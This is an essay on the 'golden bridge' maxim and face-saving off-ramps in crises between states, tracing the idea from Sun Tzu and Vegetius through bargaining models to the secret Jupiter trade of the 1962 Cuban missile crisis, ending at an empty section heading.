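# Face-saving off-ramps and the golden bridge in crises between states

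## The maxim of leaving an enemy a way out, and the terms of crisis diplomacy

In strategy and diplomacy, a golden bridge is a line of retreat that one side leaves open to a cornered adversary, in the belief that the adversary would rather retreat than fight on. The idea began as advice to generals about surrounded armies. Diplomats, negotiators and journalists now apply it to governments, usually calling it an "off-ramp". The reasoning is that a leader who has made public threats needs a way to stop without being ruined, and his opponent may have to help him find it.

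Leaving an enemy a way out makes sense because a threat moves him only if he would be better off complying than defying. Making defiance more painful gives him a reason to comply, but humiliating him, or hinting that further demands will follow, makes compliance more painful too, and the two effects can cancel out. The extreme case is a cornered adversary, for whom every available retreat looks worse than a gamble he will probably lose.

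### From an outlet to a golden bridge

Some 2,500 years ago, Sun Tzŭ, the Chinese author traditionally credited with *The Art of War*, wrote, "When you surround an army, leave an outlet free," and told generals not to press a desperate foe too hard. Lionel Giles's English edition of 1910 prints these lines with remarks by Chinese commentators, who treat the advice as tactical rather than merciful. Tu Mu, a ninth-century poet and official, explained that the object is "to make him believe that there is a road to safety", because a man who believes this stops fighting with the courage of despair. He then added, "After that, you may crush him." On this reading, the outlet is bait and need not lead to safety as long as the enemy thinks it does.

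Another commentator, Ho Shih, told a story about what happens when an enemy has no way out. In 945 a much larger Khitan army surrounded a Chinese force in near-desert. The wells ran dry and the men squeezed moisture out of mud. Their general, Fu Yen-ch'ing, decided that death was better than captivity, attacked under cover of a sandstorm, routed the Khitans and broke out.

Sun Tzŭ draws the opposite advice for one's own troops from the same observation: "Place your army on death ground, and it will survive." The German Marshall Fund's *The Return of Classical Strategy*, a commentary on the Iran war, applies this line to governments, arguing that leaders who see no acceptable retreat come to prefer risks they once refused. The extension is sensible, but Sun Tzŭ was advising a general about his own soldiers, who face death in a way that a cabinet usually does not. Showing that governments behave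 like trapped soldiers would require evidence about governments.

The Roman writer Frontinus, who governed Britain in the first century, gave a chapter of his collection of stratagems to letting an enemy escape. In six of its ten historical examples, the exit is a trap. At Lake Trasimene, Hannibal opened his ranks to encircled Romans who were fighting furiously, then cut them down as they ran. Agesilaus of Sparta let a hemmed-in Theban force out, then closed round it again.

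The other four entries show that the humane version of the maxim, with its concern for reputation, is about as old in Europe as the murderous one. The Senate gave retreating Gauls provisions and boats to cross the Tiber. Themistocles stopped the Athenians from destroying the bridge by which Xerxes, the Persian king, could leave Europe, because he preferred to have the Persians gone than fighting in desperation. Pyrrhus of Epirus let the defenders of a captured city go, and he also advised against pressing hard on any fleeing enemy, partly because an enemy who knows that the victor will not hunt him down is readier to withdraw the next time.

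The most widely read manual, Vegetius's *Epitome of Military Science*, written around 390, passed on the murderous version of the maxim. In the chapter heading, Vegetius advised offering the enemy an escape route so that they would be easier to destroy in flight. He reasoned that trapped men draw courage from desperation, so even a few weak ones become a match for their enemies. If they see a way out, they all think of running. Men who run turn away the weapons they could have defended themselves with, and a bigger crowd in panic only means a bigger slaughter. Vegetius credited the maxim to Scipio Africanus, the Roman general who defeated Hannibal.

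Neither Sun Tzŭ's verse nor Scipio's saying mentions a golden bridge. Frontinus reports Scipio as saying that a commander should not merely give the enemy a road (*via*) to flee by but build one for him. The Electronic Manipulus florum reproduces a medieval extract from Vegetius (*Milicia k*) that also refers to a road. In a 1767 English translation of Vegetius's *De Re Militari*, Scipio recommends "a golden bridge" for "a flying enemy". The translator's readers already knew the phrase.

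They knew it from proverbs, in which the bridge was at first often silver. In Rabelais's *Gargantua* (1534) the giant forbids a pursuit, because despair multiplies an enemy's strength, and tells his men to make the fugitives a bridge of silver and send them home. By 1615 the saying was familiar enough for Cervantes to joke about it. Don Quixote, just trampled by a herd of bulls, shouts after the herdsmen that he is not one of those who would build a fleeing enemy a silver bridge. The Connexion, an English-language newspaper in France, also dates the French *pont d'or* to the sixteenth century and explains it as a way to avoid provoking a beaten enemy into retaliation. These versions no longer involve slaughter, and the victor offers the bridge so that the enemy will leave.

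By the end of the nineteenth century, the expression no longer referred to an enemy either. *Bridge of Gold*, an entry in Brewer's *Dictionary of Phrase and Fable* (1894), defined it as letting a man "retreat from a false position without loss of dignity". This is already the diplomatic meaning, with no reference to an army.

### Liddell Hart, Kennedy and Ury

B. H. Liddell Hart, a British army captain who became one of the best-known military writers of his time, applied the maxim to the nuclear age in *Deterrent or Defense* (1960). Many people learned the book's best-remembered lines from a review by John F. Kennedy, then a senator running for president. *Book Review by Senator John F. Kennedy of "Deterrent or Defense"* (Kennedy, 1960), published in the *Saturday Review* on 3 September 1960, recommended "a few impressive lines of advice" from the book, including "Never corner an opponent,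 and always assist him to save face." The *Marine Corps Gazette* reprinted the review in November 1961 as *A review of B. H. Liddell Hart's 1960 book* (Kennedy, 1961), and readers who find it there could easily assume that Kennedy wrote it as president.

Writers usually quote the sentence without its context. Liddell Hart's list begins with "Keep strong, if possible", and only then moves on to coolness, patience and the opponent's face. Kennedy spent most of the review on missiles, mobile troops and NATO divisions, and argued that Moscow would not take arms control seriously while it thought the United States was open to surprise attack. Both men saw face-saving as a way for a strong side to use its strength once it had the other side's attention, not as a substitute for strength. Kennedy praised the maxim in an election year, but only the records of the Cuban crisis two years later can settle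 whether it guided him as president.

William Ury, an American negotiation scholar, did much to popularize the phrase "golden bridge". In *Getting Past No* (1991), the sequel to his and Roger Fisher's *Getting to Yes*, building a golden bridge is the fourth of five steps for dealing with an uncooperative opponent. In a passage quoted in Wolters Kluwer's post *Revisiting Ury's Golden Bridge*, he argues that pushing the other side makes agreement harder, because the proposal remains the negotiator's, the other side's interests remain unmet, and saying yes looks like giving in. He says the negotiator should instead "reframe a retreat from their position as an advance toward a better solution". Ury credits the idea to Sun Tzŭ, but the post reports finding no such phrase in the translations consulted and calls Ury's concept and Sun Tzŭ's polar opposites.

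Tu Mu and Ury both offer an opponent an alternative to fighting, because an opponent without one is dangerous. Tu Mu's outlet has to look safe only until the enemy breaks ranks, whereas Ury's bridge has to stay safe after the other side has crossed it, because he wants an agreement that both sides will keep. This creates a problem for anyone who offers an honest way out. A deceiver would also make the exit look safe, so a government deciding whether to take one has good reason to ask whether it is a trap.

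### The terms

An invented crisis makes it easier to tell the terms apart. The president of a small state sends troops into a disputed valley and declares on television that they will stay until a larger neighbour closes a radar station on the ridge above. The neighbour refuses and mobilises.

*Face* is standing in the eyes of one's own public, allies and rivals, as distinct from material gains and losses. If the president brings the troops home she loses face, even if the valley holds nothing but rocks. *Audience costs* are narrower: the political price a leader pays for making a public threat and then backing down. She pays them if voters who never cared about the valley throw her out for saying one thing and doing another. (Had she withdrawn without ever making the speech, she might have paid for the withdrawal but not for the broken word.)

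A leader has *tied hands* when public commitments have made backing down politically damaging, as the broadcast has for the president. Leaders sometimes tie their hands on purpose, because a threat is easier to believe when abandoning it would hurt the leader who made it. She may have chosen television for that reason. The speech will have served her well if the neighbour yields, but otherwise it will make it harder for her to back down.

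A *concession* is something of substance that one side gives up to the other, as when the neighbour closes the radar station. An *off-ramp* is a specific arrangement that lets a side leave a crisis on terms it can accept, such as a plan under which United Nations observers take over the valley on the day both armies pull back. An off-ramp may include a concession, but this one does not, since the radar keeps running. An *assurance* is a promise not to punish a side that complies and not to press it for more. The neighbour might pledge, with a third state as witness, to stay out of the empty valley and not to claim the next one.

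Suppose the president's rivals at home intend to put her on trial if she withdraws. A night attack with one chance in ten of success may look better to her than withdrawing, though it is plainly bad for her country. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. Her situation differs from ordinary embarrassment because a gracefully worded communiqué would not protect her from trial.

### Three things that an off-ramp is not

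Critics of a proposed off-ramp often call it appeasement, and sometimes they are right. Appeasement means meeting a rival's demands in the hope that he will then be content. At Munich in 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany should have the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia that Hitler had threatened to take by force. Hitler did not withdraw from anything, whereas a side that takes an off-ramp stops something it was doing or leaves somewhere it was. The distinction is less clear when the way out is itself a prize. If the neighbour closes the radar station and also cedes the valley, the president has won, and other governments may conclude that they can gain by starting crises. A rough test is whether the side that began the crisis ends it with more than it had before. The test is rough because a trade can leave a state better off in one respect and worse off in another,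 and the two governments will disagree about whether it gained overall.

An ultimatum with a deadline always gives the target a formal way out, which is to meet the demand by the date and avoid the penalty. But it makes compliance look like obedience, and a short deadline leaves the target little time to prepare another explanation for complying. During the Iran war, President Trump described renewed diplomacy as Iran's "last chance" and warned of severe consequences if talks failed. Tehran, as the German Marshall Fund commentary notes, answered that no such talks were taking place. One episode proves little, and Iran may have had other reasons for the denial, but the denial is what one would expect from a government for which being seen to talk had become a form of submission. An ultimatum and a face-saving exit can also work together if the deadline stays private and the exit is public.

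Exile or amnesty gives a ruler a way out, but the state may gain nothing from it. It suits cases where the ruler's fear for his own safety is the obstacle to peace. In 1814 the powers that had defeated Napoleon gave him the island of Elba, the title of emperor and the promise of an income from France. The restored French monarchy never paid the income, and within a year he had landed in France with a small army. An off-ramp usually leaves the leader in office, so it has to satisfy the people who can remove him.

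### Substance, a story and safety

An off-ramp can give an opponent a substantive concession, a way to justify the settlement at home, and safety after it complies. Proposals that offer only one of these are often mistaken for complete off-ramps.

Substance is whatever changes on the ground or in law, and generals and ministers can count it. If the president really fears the radar because it guides artillery, no wording can substitute for removing it. A story is an account of the retreat that the leader's own public and allies will accept, such as that the troops went in to draw the world's attention to the valley, the United Nations is now there, and the mission is over. A story can be easy to provide, but the leader cannot do it alone, because the neighbour has to leave it unchallenged. A foreign minister who boasts that the enemy ran takes back part of what his government gave. Substance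 and story can also conflict. A concession that must stay secret, as the American half of the missile trade over Cuba did in 1962, cannot serve as a public story for the side that receives it.

Safety is the hardest to deliver because it depends on the stronger side's restraint later, when the troops have gone and the leverage with them. Pyrrhus relied on a reputation for letting fugitives go. States also use witnesses, treaties and withdrawals in stages, so that neither side is fully exposed. None of these removes the doubt that Tu Mu's comment ought to raise about any offered way out. An offer that is generous in the wrong respect may also achieve nothing. The president who expects a trial may still prefer the night attack, even with the radar station dismantled and the United Nations in the valley.

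## What bargaining models say about cornered opponents

The president who expects a trial ranks the night attack above every retreat open to her. Formal models of crisis bargaining start from such rankings. The modeller assigns a number to each possible outcome for each side, then works out what both would do if they chose well. Readers who disagree with the result can then see which assumption to dispute.

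James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive and risky, the two sides could nearly always reach a settlement that leaves both better off than fighting. He gave two main reasons why leaders might still miss such a settlement. First, each side has private knowledge of its own strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it. Second, one side may be unable to commit itself to keeping the terms. If Fearon is right, leaders should rarely be cornered, because an acceptable off-ramp nearly always exists in principle, and the puzzle is why they fail to find it or do not dare to take it.

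### How two leaders lock each other in

A year earlier, Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, had modelled a crisis as a contest of endurance. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs audience costs, which grow as the public confrontation goes on. Each leader knows how he ranks war against a settlement but has to guess how the other does.

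In an invented example, a king and a premier quarrel in public. The king would lose 10 points by going to war, and the premier 15. Backing down would lose either of them one point on the first day and one more point each day after that. For the first ten days, neither would rather fight than back down. On day eleven the king would lose more by backing down than by fighting, and on day sixteen so would the premier. From then on neither will back down, even if both are calm and well informed, and they fight a war that each would have accepted a smaller loss to avoid when the quarrel began.

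If the premier had known the king's figure, she would have realized that he would become unwilling to back down before she did, and she would have given way on day one. She stays in because she thinks he may be bluffing. Her doubt shrinks as the days pass, since a king who dreaded war would probably have backed down early, when doing so would have hurt him less. The growing harm from backing down therefore traps the two leaders but also helps them, because watching who stays in shows each of them whether the other would really fight.

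In the model, visible military strength and visible interests have no direct effect on who backs down once the crisis has begun, because both sides knew about them beforehand and a leader who found them discouraging would have stayed out. The side with the stronger domestic audience is less likely to back down. Fearon suggested that this gives democracies an advantage, but he counted kings, rival ministers and politburos as audiences as well as voters, so an autocrat who fears his own politburo can also find it hard to back down.

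In this model, a face-saving formula reduces the embarrassment of backing down. If a United Nations resolution lowered the premier's embarrassment by five points, she would prefer retreat to war until day twenty instead of day fifteen, and the diplomats would have five more days. But if the king knows that she can retreat with less embarrassment, he learns less about her willingness to fight from her staying in the crisis, and he may hold out longer as a result. The formula is least likely to have this effect if it arrives late, after both leaders have learned what they can from each other's persistence, but a mediator who waits that long may find that one of them can no longer retreat.

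Leaders can still have good reason to make commitments that leave them cornered. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon compared tying hands, which makes backing down more damaging, with "sinking costs", which means paying for a signal in advance, for instance by mobilising troops. Mobilisation costs the same whether or not the leader later backs down, so it does not make retreat any worse. Leaders in the model nevertheless do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a higher risk of war. The political damage from retreat may also become very large. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Trager estimated from survey experiments that a president could sometimes prefer fighting a war he would not win to backing down.

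### The last chance to turn aside

The idea of tying one's own hands is older than Fearon's model. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) describes how the United States had to persuade others after 1945 that it would go to war for distant allies, and how Thomas Schelling, an American economist, supplied a conceptual solution from game theory. In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling observed that the party who makes the final concession does so because he thinks the other will not concede. A bargainer can therefore gain by giving up his own freedom to concede, provided the other side sees him do it.

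In "The Art of Commitment", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling quotes the anarchist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, who walks around London carrying explosives. The police leave him alone because they believe he would detonate the explosives, whether or not he really would.

Schelling also explains in this chapter why a commitment of this kind must leave the other side an exit. When both sides dread a collision, he argues, the advantage often lies with the one who arranges things so that only the other can still prevent it. He calls this the "last clear chance", a phrase from accident law. His example is Xenophon, the Greek commander, who once faced an attack with his men's backs to an impassable ravine. The enemy could see that the Greeks were unable to retreat, but its own way home was open. When Xenophon had to storm a hill himself, he left the defenders a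 way off it.

Sun Tzŭ advised both putting one's own troops on death ground, where they cannot retreat, and leaving the enemy an outlet. Schelling explains why the two belong together. A side that commits itself leaves the decision to its opponent, which helps only if the opponent has a tolerable option. If the opponent has also given up his freedom to turn aside, neither side has a last chance to avoid the clash, as with the king and the premier on day sixteen.

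Schelling also saw that the winner may have to help with the excuse. A bargainer who gives way moves towards his opponent's terms and also suggests that his earlier firmness was a sham, which invites further demands. In the 1956 essay Schelling advises the winner to show him that a moderate concession is consistent with what he said before. The winner has to give up part of the reward, because the other side will not concede if it would lose its whole reputation for firmness by doing so. This case for saving the other side's face is more hard-headed than the one in most negotiation manuals, since it rests entirely on the winner's interest in getting the concession.

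Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), treated crises as games in which bargainers try to change each other's payoffs. Threats lower what an opponent can expect from standing firm. A bargainer can also make yielding more attractive, sometimes while giving up very little. The winner can let the loser announce the settlement first, route the demand through a mediator so that the loser accepts an appeal instead of an order, or promise not to do something it never intended to do. The loser values these gestures more than the winner minds making them, but they become harder for the winner to make when its own public wants to see the other side humiliated.

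### What it costs to make retreat easy

One drawback of making retreat easier is that a leader who expects a comfortable way out may be more willing to start a crisis. Economists call this moral hazard. A single hypothetical example can show how it arises and how large an off-ramp can be without creating it.

A leader values the present state of affairs at 50. If he starts a crisis, there is a 0.3 chance that his opponent gives in, and he values that victory at 100. Otherwise he can retreat unaided, which is worth 10 to him, or take a last gamble, a long shot worth 20 once he has allowed for its poor odds. He would gamble, since 20 is more than 10. (The low value of retreat may be his own doing. If a quiet withdrawal would have been worth 25 before he made any speeches, it was the speeches that turned him into a gambler.) Starting the crisis is therefore worth

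0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44

to him. Since 44 is less than 50, he stays out.

Now let his opponent be known for generosity, so that the leader can count on an off-ramp worth 40 whenever the opponent stands firm. He would certainly take it in preference to a gamble worth 20. But starting a crisis is now worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 40 = 58,

which is more than 50, so he starts one. The off-ramp prevents the desperate gamble and causes the crisis.

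He would take an off-ramp worth between 20 and about 28.6 if he found himself in a crisis, but he would not start a crisis to get it. If the off-ramp is worth less than 20, he gambles. The upper limit keeps the value of starting a crisis, which is 30 plus 0.7 times the off-ramp's value, below 50. That limit depends heavily on how likely he thinks the opponent is to give in.

| Chance that the opponent gives in | Value of starting a crisis, with no off-ramp | Off-ramps that stop the gamble without inviting the crisis |
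|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28 | worth 20 to 44.4 |
| 0.2 | 36 | worth 20 to 37.5 |
| 0.3 | 44 | worth 20 to 28.6 |
| 0.4 | 52 | none, because he starts a crisis anyway |

A safe off-ramp exists only when the leader would have stayed out of the crisis without any off-ramp. It is still useful because leaders do not enter every crisis by calculation. A patrol may stray over a border, an ally may drag its patron in, or a leader may overestimate his chances and find out too late. The last row of the table describes a leader who thinks that a crisis is a good bet with or without a way out. An off-ramp can still keep him from gambling once he is in the crisis, but only a firmer opponent or a better life at peace would keep him from starting it.

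Arguments about appeasement usually give too little attention to how much a leader values peace. If the leader valued the status quo at 60 instead of 50, the generous off-ramp worth 40 would no longer tempt him to start a crisis, because starting one would still be worth only 58. A government that worries about rewarding troublemakers usually considers making retreat harsher. It could also make peace more rewarding, which would let it offer a more generous off-ramp to an opponent who has blundered into a crisis.

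The leader starts the crisis because he expects the off-ramp, so a surprise offer made once he is already cornered cannot have caused the crisis. If he thought he had only a two-in-five chance of getting the exit worth 40, and expected to be left with his gamble otherwise, the fallback would be worth 28 on average. Starting a crisis would then be worth 49.6, which is just too little to justify it. Governments therefore have some reason to offer exits without signalling them in advance. They cannot do this indefinitely, because later leaders will come to expect a rescue each time they see one.

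In practice, the side making the offer does not know these numbers. Powell (2006), in *International Organization*, describes the resulting choice as a trade-off between risk and return, because a larger offer is more likely to avert war but leaves less for the side that makes it. If that side guesses that the gamble is worth 20 to its opponent and offers 21, it will get a war if the gamble is really worth 24. Offering 28 would be safer against that mistake, but it is very close to the amount that would invite the next crisis.

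### When the exit may be a trap

In the example so far, the leader believes the offer. Suppose the opponent now proposes an off-ramp worth 25, inside the safe range, but the leader thinks there is only a 70 per cent chance that the opponent will honour it. If a broken promise would leave him with nothing, the offer is worth 0.7 × 25 = 17.5 to him. This is less than the 20 he expects from gambling, so he gambles. He would accept the same terms if he thought the opponent was more than 80 per cent likely to honour them.

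The leader's decision depends heavily on how much a betrayal would hurt him. If a broken promise left him as well off as an unaided retreat, at 10, the same offer would be worth 17.5 + 0.3 × 10 = 20.5, and he would take it. An opponent who cannot gain more of the leader's trust can therefore still help by making betrayal less harmful, for example by letting the leader keep part of his army in reserve until the other side has kept its promise. Frontinus's fugitives had no such protection once they had broken ranks.

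Schelling argues in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that a threat needs a "corresponding assurance", which may be unspoken. He writes that certain death may stun the victim, "but it gives him no choice". For decades scholars gave threats far more attention than assurances. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) wrote in their experimental study, *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, that the credibility of assurances had only recently begun to receive the attention it deserves.

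Reid Pauly, an American political scientist, has since built a theory around the problem, which he calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024). In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of his book *The Art of Coercion* (2025), he writes that what coercers do to make their threats credible and severe also undermines their assurances.

Actions that make a threat believable can also make it harder for the target to believe that complying will keep it safe. An army massed on the border makes an invasion threat credible, but it will still be there after the target complies. A legislature that writes sanctions into law shows that it is serious, but the executive then needs the legislature's help to lift them. A president who calls the other government criminal convinces others that he would fight it, but also gives it reason to doubt that he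 would ever leave it alone. Fearon's tied hands have the same limitation, because a leader who publicly commits to punishing defiance has not committed to sparing a target that complies.

In the example, a coercer can increase the threat and make the leader less willing to accept an offer. Extra troops might cut the value of his gamble from 20 to 18. If they also cut his trust in the offer from 0.8 to 0.7, the expected value of an off-ramp worth 25 falls from 20 to 17.5. The leader was about to accept before the troops arrived, but he now prefers to fight because the offer has lost more value than the gamble.

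Pauly tested the argument on nuclear weapons programmes because he expected credible assurance to be hardest there. A state that gives up such a programme loses what might have protected it from a broken promise. In the 2024 article he uses the bargaining over Iran's programme to show both the logic of assurance and its effectiveness. The assurance was enough for Iran to accept limits in 2015, but the United States left the agreement in 2018, under a new president, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to it.

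### Private threats and secret deals

In standard audience-cost theory, public threats are more credible than private ones because a leader who threatens in private can back down without being punished at home. Shuhei Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) adds a domestic audience for the leader who receives the threat. A public threat then makes retreat harder for both leaders, for the sender because he has committed himself publicly, which adds to his credibility, and for the receiver because her public will see her give way under pressure. A private threat is less believable but easier to obey, and in Kurizaki's model it can be just as effective as a fully credible public one.

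In another invented case, the two effects cancel. The target would lose 50 in a war and 25 by yielding, plus another 20 in humiliation if her public knew about the threat. She is certain that the sender would carry out a public threat, so she compares a loss of 50 with a loss of 45 and yields. She thinks he would carry out a private threat only six times in ten, so she would lose 30 on average by defying it. She would lose only 25 by yielding in private, so she yields again, by the same margin. The sender is also better off making the threat in private, because if she had refused, he could have dropped the matter without his own public noticing.

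Kurizaki wrote about threats, but the reasoning also applies to deals. A government that makes a concession in private avoids a political backlash at home, so it can concede more. It can also keep looking firm to other rivals, which reduces the moral hazard because their leaders cannot plan on getting an off-ramp if they never hear that one was offered.

However, secret promises look easier to break, because no voters are watching and no allies have witnessed a signature. In the example, an off-ramp worth 25 failed because the leader put the chance that the promise would be kept at only 0.7. If a public ceremony raised his estimate to 0.9, the offer would be worth 22.5 to him and he would accept. This objection is serious because the targets who most need a quiet exit often have the most reason to fear a trick.

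Defenders of private diplomacy reply that a domestic audience is only one thing that keeps a leader honest. Anne Sartori argues, in work summarised in Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2011), that states mean what they say in private because they want others to believe them next time. Trager adds in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) that a threat, public or private, can damage the whole relationship between two states, so a government with little at stake has reason not to make one. Both arguments concern threats, but a government that breaks a secret promise also risks its credibility and its relationship with the other state. The other state can usually publish the deal, too, which may badly embarrass a leader who had denied making it.

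Publicity can hurt the leader as well. If the ceremony that raises his trust to 0.9 also embarrasses him, reducing the off-ramp's worth to him from 25 to 22, its expected value is only 19.8 and he still gambles.

The reply is weakest where the two sides do not expect to deal with each other again, or where the injured side has more to lose from exposure than the promiser. It also barely covers a successor who never made the promise and may not know about it. Secrecy therefore works much better for a concession that one side can deliver within months and the other can check for itself, such as removing a weapon, than for a twenty-year pledge of restraint.

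### From possible to common

A model can show that a claim is logically consistent. Kurizaki's model, in which private threats can work, is enough to refute the argument a theorist might have made before it, that such threats cannot work because they commit nobody to act. The example of the leader and his gamble likewise shows that making retreat easier can make war either less or more likely. It also gives the conditions for each result, so people who disagree about a real crisis can at least find out whether they disagree about the opponent's chances, his trust, or what he would face at home if he retreated.

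It is hard to know how often those conditions hold, because archives don't contain numerical values for how much leaders valued the status quo. Some of the assumptions are also plainly too neat. In Fearon's 1997 model, leaders never bluff, and Fearon himself called it a puzzle that the logic that rules out bluffing does not operate in every real case.

In *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) estimated each country's audience costs by fitting a model of repeated disputes to data on its behaviour. They found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it expects to stand firm and make its opponent back down, but that larger audience costs overall would mean more peace. The accuracy of these estimates depends on how well the model describes the way governments actually behave in disputes.

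Past crises do not easily settle the question either, because leaders choose which crises to enter. Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, showed that once a challenge has been made, threats to resist it tend to fail in the cases where they are most believable. A challenger who expected strong resistance and went ahead anyway probably means to fight. Audience costs are similarly hard to find in the record, because leaders who fear them avoid the empty threats that would incur them. Gartzke and Lupu had doubts about audience cost theory themselves, but they were still not convinced by case studies presented as evidence against it. Off-ramps present the same difficulty. A government is most likely to offer one when it already fears that the other side will not stop, so any list of crises with off-ramps will include many that were going badly before anyone made an offer.

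## The archives on Cuba, 1962: the secret Jupiter trade

The bargaining models leave open whether a government under pressure will trust a secret promise. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 ended with such a promise, and it is unusually well documented. Kennedy secretly taped his advisers' debates, and Russia has since released the report the Soviet ambassador sent home the night he received the offer.

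The crisis began when American planes photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. Kennedy demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles and ordered a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, to stop more weapons from reaching the island. He worked out his policy with about a dozen advisers, the Executive Committee of the National Security Council (ExComm). By Saturday 27 October the sites were nearly ready, and the American military wanted to attack them.

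The public settlement the following day was that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles and the United States would give assurances not to invade Cuba. Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

### The missiles in Turkey

The Jupiters were poor weapons. As Bernstein explains in *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (1980), they took hours to fire, were inaccurate, and could be disabled by a sniper's bullet. They would have been useful only in a first strike, and they gave the Soviet Union a reason to hit Turkey early in any war. In February 1961 a congressional committee urged the new Kennedy administration not to start building sites for the fifteen Jupiters Eisenhower had promised the Turks, and to send a Polaris missile submarine instead.

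Kennedy went ahead with the missiles anyway, largely to avoid a loss of face. Turkey's leaders valued them as a sign of their country's importance to NATO. In June 1961, after Khrushchev took a hard line with Kennedy at the Vienna summit, George McGhee of the State Department advised that cancelling the missiles "might seem a weakness". They became operational in about July 1962. Several memoirists later claimed that Kennedy had already ordered their removal and that officials had ignored him, but Bernstein found only an August 1962 directive asking the Defense Department what could be done to get them out.

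Two months later, Kennedy could therefore offer to trade the Jupiter missiles, which he hardly wanted. Giving them up would do almost no military harm, but he would look as though he had sacrificed an ally under threat.

### Khrushchev's letters of 26 and 27 October

On Friday 26 October the American embassy in Moscow received a long, emotional private letter and cabled it to Washington as *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962). Khrushchev insisted the weapons were in Cuba only to protect it from invasion, and reminded Kennedy of the failed landing by American-backed exiles the year before. If Kennedy promised not to invade, he wrote, "the necessity for the presence of our military specialists in Cuba would disappear." He did not quite say the missiles would leave, and he did not mention Turkey.

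The letter already contained the story Khrushchev would need if he retreated. If the missiles were there to prevent an invasion, a promise not to invade would mean they had served their purpose.

On Saturday morning, Khrushchev publicly increased his demands. In *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 27, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962), he offered to remove the weapons from Cuba if the United States removed its "analogous means" from Turkey. United Nations representatives would inspect both countries. Moscow would promise not to invade Turkey, Washington would promise not to invade Cuba, and everything would be finished within a month. Khrushchev observed that Kennedy was alarmed by missiles ninety miles away, but that Turkey bordered the Soviet Union and the two countries' sentries could see each other.

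This gave Khrushchev a better story than Friday's letter had, because it treated the two powers as equals. It also required Kennedy to concede publicly.

Nobody in Washington knew why the terms had changed overnight. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suspected that Kremlin hard-liners had overruled Khrushchev. Llewellyn Thompson, the administration's leading expert on the Soviet Union, wondered whether Moscow had read a remark by the Austrian foreign minister as an American hint. When Bundy and Blight published the transcripts in *October 27, 1962* (1987), they still called the connection between the letters a mystery.

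Moscow could have picked up the idea of a trade from several places. The columnist Walter Lippmann proposed one in the *Washington Post* on 25 October. The same day, the Belgian ambassador to NATO privately suggested the deal that Khrushchev would demand two days later. A State Department paper from Robert Kennedy's files, published by the National Security Archive (2012), raised the possibility of putting the missile bases in both Cuba and Turkey under United Nations control. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered to stand down the American-made Thor missiles in England temporarily to "help the Russians save face". President Kennedy liked this idea but worried, as Bernstein relates, that it would encourage the Soviets to ask for the removal of the missiles in Turkey and Italy as well.

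### The argument in the Cabinet Room

Kennedy saw at once that Saturday's offer would be hard to refuse. He told his advisers that to any rational man "it will look like a very fair trade". He said he would struggle to explain an attack on Cuba when he could have had the Soviet missiles removed in exchange for Jupiters he already wanted to remove.

Almost everyone else in the room opposed the trade. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department reported that the Turks regarded the idea as anathema. George Ball of the State Department warned that even raising it with the Turks would spread the news through Western Europe. Bundy said NATO would conclude that the United States was selling its allies for its own interests. He called this view irrational and crazy, but also "a terribly powerful fact".

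Kennedy replied that the allies were judging the trade without knowing the alternative. If he refused it and bombed Cuba, the Soviets might seize West Berlin or strike Turkey, and the allies would then wish he had accepted. "We all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow," he said.

The advisers objected more to the appearance of a trade than to losing the Jupiters. That afternoon Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara proposed disabling the Jupiters before attacking Cuba, so that the Soviets would have less reason to hit Turkey. Kennedy pointed out that if he was going to remove the Jupiters, he could have the deal the Soviets were offering. Bundy answered that disabling them as a favour to the Turks was politically quite different from trading them away. According to the minutes Bernstein used, Vice President Lyndon Johnson later asked why they were not prepared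 to trade the missiles if they were prepared to give them up.

Thompson suggested the way forward by considering how Khrushchev could save face. Kennedy was sure that Khrushchev, having publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey, could not now settle for less. Thompson disagreed, and in the transcript that Bundy and Blight published, he says that the important thing for Khrushchev is to be able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion". Two years earlier, Kennedy had praised Liddell Hart's advice about saving an opponent's face, but on the tape he talks mostly about how a refusal would look to the world and what a war would do to NATO.

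Kennedy's colleagues therefore urged him to accept the terms of Friday's letter and leave Saturday's demand for later. Historians call this the "Trollope ploy", after an Anthony Trollope plot in which a woman treats a vague gesture as a marriage proposal. Kennedy agreed to try it, though he expected Khrushchev to repeat the demand about Turkey.

Kennedy replied that evening in *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (Kennedy, 1962), which the White House gave to the press. He required work on the missile sites to stop first. If the Soviets then removed the weapons under United Nations supervision, the United States would lift the quarantine and "give assurances against an invasion of Cuba". Kennedy did not mention Turkey, but said he was willing to discuss "other armaments" once the Cuban problem was settled.

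Meanwhile, the pressure to attack had grown. A missile fired from Cuba had shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a major air strike by Monday, followed by an invasion.

### What Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin

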